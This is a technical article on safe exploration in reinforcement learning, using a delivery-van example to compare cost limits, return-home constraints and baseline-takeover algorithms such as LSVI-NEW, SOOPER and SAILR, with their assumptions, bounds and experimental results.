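Choosing routes uniformly has an expected cost of 0.25 a day, so the dispatcher can follow the rule every day and still expect about 25 damaged loads over 100 days. That is tolerable because the firm can replace a load. If each accident destroyed the firm's only van, the same policy would end the business after four days on average. A 95% chance of keeping the van for 1,000 days would require a daily accident risk of about 1 in 19,500.

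Trips with several decisions are even more dangerous. Suppose a trip passes through five junctions, each with four exits, one of which is fatal. A driver who picks exits at random dies with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76.

### Limits on trips, steps and states

The rules so far have mostly limited the expected cost of a whole episode. A designer could instead limit the cost of each step, or forbid the agent from entering any state it can't recover from. A policy can meet one of these requirements while breaking another.

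A van that scrapes a hedge at each of ten junctions, at a cost of 0.05 each time, stays within the limit of 0.10 per step, but its total of 0.50 exceeds the limit of 0.30 per trip. A route that wrecks one load in ten, at a cost of 1 per wreck, has an expected cost of 0.10 per trip, which is within the trip limit, but each wreck exceeds the limit per step. A van that rolls gently into a steep valley damages nothing, so it meets both cost limits even though it can't get out.

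Choosing routes uniformly at random is safe for the dispatcher because good routes offset bad ones on average. When the limit applies to every step, good actions can't offset bad ones, so a random policy is safe only if every action it might pick meets the limit.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on what can happen later. Mao and colleagues, whose web-request balancer falls back on a shortest-queue rule, work backwards from bad states and call a state "doomed" if every available action has some chance of leading to a bad state or to one already known to be doomed. This definition is too strict for most physical tasks. For example, it would count every state on the road as doomed if every available action carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal breakdown.

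A baseline used for recovery must also be safe from the state the learner has reached, not just from the start of the trip. The earlier baseline that takes the north road would turn left on either road, although turning left on the south road destroys the load. Its expected cost is zero from the start, but if the learner takes the south road and then hands over, the baseline turns left and loses the load. Choosing the route at random, as the dispatcher does with a die, no longer helps once the van is on route A.

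### Keeping a way home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent can probably return home if it is recalled at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98. For a helicopter learning to fly, home is a safe landing. They don't require certainty because an unlucky sequence of events can break almost any machine.

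The return policy has to work given what the agent knows. Suppose a driver takes a van into a town with two bridges back. One of them will collapse under the van, and the driver doesn't know which. A safe way home exists, but the driver has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning with average probabilities can hide this kind of risk. Suppose the only way back is a ferry that either runs every day or has closed for good, and the driver thinks these are equally likely. The driver's chance of getting home is then 50%, however long the wait. A planner that uses averages treats each day as a separate 50% chance that the ferry runs, so it calculates that a driver who waits ten days will almost certainly get home.

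A list of forbidden moves doesn't solve the problem either, because safety is a property of the whole policy. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same move.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the requirement with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The planner uses average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and p is the probability that it always works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt.

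If the driver is 90% sure that the ferry still runs, the penalty is 0.18 a day. Writing v for the estimated chance of getting home:

v = −0.18 + 0.90 + 0.10v

This gives v = 0.80. The true chance is 0.90, so the method's estimate of the risk of being stranded is twice the true risk. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid-world experiments. The algorithm first finds the best policy for getting back from every state, then finds the exploration policy that learns the most while keeping the estimated chance of getting back above the chosen level.

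They tested it on a simulated Mars rover, using real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its terrain map in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
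| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with average probabilities and no penalty did just as badly, even with a required chance of safety of 0.98. Although caution usually slows learning, the rover needed some caution to keep learning. Too much still reduced how much it learned, since the rover learned almost five times as much with a required chance of 0.70 as with 0.98.

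The 0.98 figure does not guarantee a 98% chance of getting back to the landing site after 15,000 steps. The published algorithm plans again after every step and treats the agent's current position as home each time, so small risks can accumulate.

### A limit at every step

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study a limit that applies at each step. Each move from one state to the next has a safety value, which the learner observes with noise and which must not exceed the limit. With high probability, their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, obeys the limit at every step of every episode.

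An action is safe only if every state it might lead to is safe. LSVI-NEW checks this by working backwards from the last step. For example, it accepts an action at step 4 only if every transition it could cause has a pessimistic safety value within the limit and leads to a state with an acceptable action at step 5. It then applies the same test to step 3. An agent that follows the accepted actions therefore never reaches a state where every action is dangerous.

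This requires a lot of advance knowledge:

- The learner knows a safe set of states and actions to start with, including the exact safety value of one move at each step.
- It knows which states each action could lead to, though not how likely they are.
- It knows the rewards.
- The transition probabilities and safety values are linear functions of known features.

Shi and colleagues explain why the list of possible next states for each action is essential. If the list leaves out a dangerous state, the learner may end up there. If it includes a dangerous state that the action can't lead to, the learner may avoid the best action forever.

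They also assume that the learner can move gradually from a known safe action towards any other. That is reasonable for a steering angle, but a van at a fork can't take a road halfway between left and right.

The algorithm has to be optimistic about more than the current step. A driver may know that a turn is safe but be unable to take it because nobody has checked the road beyond. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses to the estimated reward for uncertainty about the next move, later steps and the start of the episode.

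Write Δ for the room that the starting set leaves for exploration. It is the limit minus the highest known safety value in that set, less an allowance for how much the outcomes of one action can differ. With m features, the regret of LSVI-NEW is at most of order

mH³√(mT)/Δ

up to logarithms. Shi and colleagues also prove that for long enough runs, any safe algorithm can be made to lose at least the larger of

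mH√T/(16√2) and H/(24Δ²)

With four features, five steps, 10,000 episodes and Δ = 0.05, the two parts of the lower bound are 88 and 83. Halving Δ would raise the second to 333. The upper bound, ignoring constants, is 2 million, but no policy could lose more than 50,000 over those episodes. The upper bound falls below the largest possible loss only after 16 million episodes.

Shi and colleagues describe the gap between the bounds as a factor of H²√m, which is 50 in this example. In long runs, the bounds also differ by a factor of 1/Δ, which is 20 here. The lower bound still shows that a small margin makes learning harder under this rule, as it does under a limit on expected cost.

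The dispatcher couldn't use LSVI-NEW to prevent all damage. Every route has some chance of wrecking the load, so no action passes the check.

### Handing over partway through

A learner can also start an episode itself and let the baseline finish if necessary. S-OPS chooses between the two at random before the episode starts, whereas a takeover rule monitors the episode and switches to the baseline while the baseline can still finish within the limit.

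*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm of this type called SOOPER. Before each step, the learner proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the learner took this action and the baseline then controlled the rest of the episode. If the total is below τ, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the baseline takes over immediately and keeps control until the episode ends.

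Suppose the cost of a trip is the fraction of the load that gets damaged, and the limit is again 0.30. A trip might go like this:

| Step | Damage so far | Forecast for the proposed action, then the baseline | Total | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Learner |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Learner |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.33 | Baseline, to the end |

The handover at step 3 comes in time because the check at step 2 already included the cost of letting the baseline drive from step 3 onwards in its total of 0.25. Each check that the learner passes therefore ensures that the baseline can take over at the next step without exceeding the cost limit. Before the first step, the baseline is safe by assumption.

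This works on average, but not in every state. Suppose a shortcut leads to a good road nine times in ten and to an icy road otherwise. The baseline's remaining cost is 0.10 from the good road and 1 from the icy road, where the load is certain to be lost. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so the learner may take the shortcut. One time in ten, the baseline then takes over on the icy road and cannot save the load. SOOPER limits how often this happens but doesn't prevent it.

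SOOPER also discounts costs, so later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an accident 300 steps into the episode counts about 5% as much as one at the start. A designer who cares equally about late accidents would have to set a tighter limit.

For the dispatcher's one-step task, the rule would be stricter than the original limit. Route A has an expected cost of 0.60, so the baseline would take over every time the learner proposed A. The learner could never carry out the best permitted policy, which takes A on a quarter of days, and would earn at most 0.50 a day. In return, the learner would never knowingly send a parcel by a route twice as risky as the limit. SOOPER's regret theorem does not cover this task, because it assumes a continuous range of actions and a best policy that stays strictly below the limit.

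### Where the forecast comes from

SOOPER learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates its own uncertainty. Ideally, the forecast would be the baseline's highest expected cost in any model consistent with the data, but that worst case is too hard to compute. Wendl and colleagues instead use the model's central prediction and add a penalty to each step's cost, proportional to the model's uncertainty at that step. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the forecast is never below the worst case.

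The charge in the proof is very large. It equals the uncertainty multiplied by

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

where γ is the discount factor, n is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the confidence region, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is a bound on costs and on a quantity from the model. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the multiplier is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.0001 at a single step would then add 0.59 to the forecast, about twice the dispatcher's entire limit.

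The learner practises inside its model, where it can try dangerous actions without harming anyone. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from that point. This encourages it to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better than the baseline. The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Over time, this narrows the forecast and makes more actions available.

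When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings from the simulated episodes, the learner got no signal that it was triggering the baseline. It continued to incur high costs in two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a race car. With the early endings, the baseline took over less often as training went on.

### What SOOPER assumes and proves

The safety theorem guarantees with high probability that the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within the limit. It assumes that noise is Gaussian, that small changes in state or action have effects of known maximum size, and that the true system always lies inside the model's confidence region.

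The baseline must satisfy the limit from the start of the episode in every model that was plausible before learning began. Its true expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. The left-turning baseline fails this second condition on the south road, where its cost is 1 and the cost of turning right is 0. Without this condition, a forecast based on the baseline could block a good policy no matter how much data the learner collected.

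The baseline in the theorem chooses a central action and adds Gaussian noise, which the regret proof uses. The proof has to bound the learner's uncertainty about actions that the best policy would take but SOOPER doesn't yet allow. The noise gives the baseline some probability of trying actions close to these, so its own data eventually reduce the uncertainty. Coverage helps again here, though the actions vary much less than they would under a uniform choice among all actions.

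The regret after T episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) × √T

where Γ is the largest amount of information that the data could provide about the system. Γ itself grows with T, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than T^(1/7). That holds for very smooth systems, but it is a demanding condition. Earlier methods of this type usually explored without regard to reward and then optimised, so they had guarantees for the final policy only. SOOPER's bound covers the reward lost while learning as well.

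### From simulators to a race car

Most of the evidence for SOOPER comes from simulation. In five tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious baseline in a simulator with the wrong dynamics, then continued training in one with the correct dynamics. They recorded the highest cost at any point in training, usually averaged over 128 runs of the task, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks. In each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included two common constrained learning methods that don't guarantee safety during training.

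It also stayed within the limit when the learner saw only small greyscale images of a pole on a cart, and when the baseline came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. In another test, Wendl and colleagues disturbed the learner's actions with random noise of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem requires noise that is Gaussian and added to the next state. This noise met neither condition, but the costs still stayed within the limit.

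The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline came from a physics-based simulator that didn't capture all the real car's delays. Over five repetitions, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and it finished with roughly twice the baseline's reward.

That is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, though only for one car and one task. The published results are average costs, which suit a theorem about expected cost. Individual runs could have gone over the limit even if the average stayed within it, so we can learn little from the tests about whether SOOPER could protect a machine that can't survive one crash.

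Another simulation compared a baseline that could already drive towards a goal with one that only stopped the robot whenever it got into trouble. The robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one the first baseline had learned to reach. The stopping baseline kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with the first baseline. Learners that started from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes with either baseline as a backup.

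### Comparing each action with the baseline's

An earlier algorithm, SAILR, uses a different trigger (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*). It compares the risk of the learner's proposed action with the risk of the baseline's action in the same state, assuming that the baseline chooses every later action in both cases. The baseline steps in if the learner's action is riskier by more than a small threshold η. This difference in risk is called the advantage.

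SOOPER would hand over to the baseline on the icy road even though the baseline can't save the load. SAILR would let the learner continue, because the learner's action is no worse than the baseline's when both lead to the same loss. Wagener and colleagues see this as a strength, since intervening there would restrict the learner for no benefit. SAILR needs the baseline to be safe only when it is run from the start of the episode. If no step adds more than η to the risk, the total risk stays close to the baseline's.

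On the south road, this freedom comes too late. At the start of the trip, SAILR judges the south road by what the left-turning baseline would do next, which is to destroy the load. It therefore blocks the turn, and the learner never discovers that going south and turning right is safe. The proven loss from such blocks is at most

2P/(1 − γ)

where P is the probability that SAILR would override the best policy at some point. With γ = 0.99 and P = 5%, that is 10, out of a highest possible reward of 100.

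Combining several baselines can reduce this loss. Wagener and colleagues show how to do this by using the lowest risk of any baseline. If the dispatcher also had a baseline that always turned right, the combined rule would allow the south road.

SAILR also trains a policy that can later run by itself. For the learner, each intervention ends the episode and adds a penalty of −1, which discourages actions that trigger one. SOOPER's estimate of the baseline's remaining reward plays a similar role.

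Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots: a point that had to circle quickly inside a narrow region, and a running half-cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations during training than the constrained learning methods it was compared with. The version that used a simple height rule had no violations, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. The versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without intervention. A clean training record can therefore be due to the intervention, even when the learned policy is unsafe by itself.

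### Switching on a measurement

In Mao and colleagues' request balancer, the learner chooses a server for each request and how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. Duplicates help when one server is slow, but too many can overload them all. When a queue reaches 100 requests, the balancer switches to sending each request to the shortest queue until every queue is empty. This trigger needs no forecast because the balancer can measure queue length directly.

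In simulation, the queues began to grow without limit within the first 1% of the experiment when the learner had no fallback. With the fallback, the learner still triggered takeovers regularly early in training but recovered each time. On two of the simulated workloads, its final policy had response times 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed rule for each.

Penalising the learner for triggering the fallback need not distort the policy it eventually learns. Mao and colleagues prove that if the best policy never enters a forbidden state, it remains the best however heavily the designer penalises those states. The proof doesn't apply if the best policy would sometimes enter a forbidden state, for example by letting a queue grow past 100.

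A threshold on a measurement works well here because a long queue can be undone. The fallback can always clear the backlog if the servers have enough total capacity, so it doesn't matter much that queues sometimes grew well past 100 before they shrank. For a van near a cliff, the equivalent measurement would be its distance from the edge. The threshold would have to leave room to brake on the worst possible surface, so choosing it would require a forecast.

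### When the forecast is wrong

A takeover can prevent harm only if it is triggered in time. SOOPER and SAILR both depend on estimates of what will happen after a step the learner may never have taken, and those estimates are likely to be least accurate where data are scarce. Mao and colleagues criticize an earlier robotics method for this problem, because it switched according to a learned value, and they prefer a strict condition that engineers can inspect.

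Wagener and colleagues reply with a bound on the damage. If the estimated risks are never wrong by more than ε, SAILR's risk of failure rises by at most about

(1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ)

The error accumulates because it enters at every step. With γ = 0.99, it grows by a factor of 199, so an estimate that is off by only 0.001 could add about 0.20 to the risk. The paper also proposes refining the estimates with new data, but a learner can't collect more data after it has driven off the cliff.

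Wendl and colleagues rely on the penalty for uncertainty, which should make SOOPER hand over early wherever its model is unreliable. They measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. They found this reliable in their experiments and note that designers can recalibrate such estimates after training. The theorem, however, assumes that the uncertainty estimates are valid, and measuring disagreement doesn't guarantee that. If the training data includes no ice, all the networks may wrongly predict a dry road, and because they agree, the estimated uncertainty will be low. The tests with random noise don't rule this out, since noise affects every run and a patch of ice may be missing from all the data.

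The consequences of such an error also depend on whether the agent can try again. SOOPER learns in episodes, each starting from a fresh state, so the race car loses one run if it hits a tyre. Learning from a single unbroken run and enforcing limits on particular states with high probability are still open problems, according to Wendl and colleagues.
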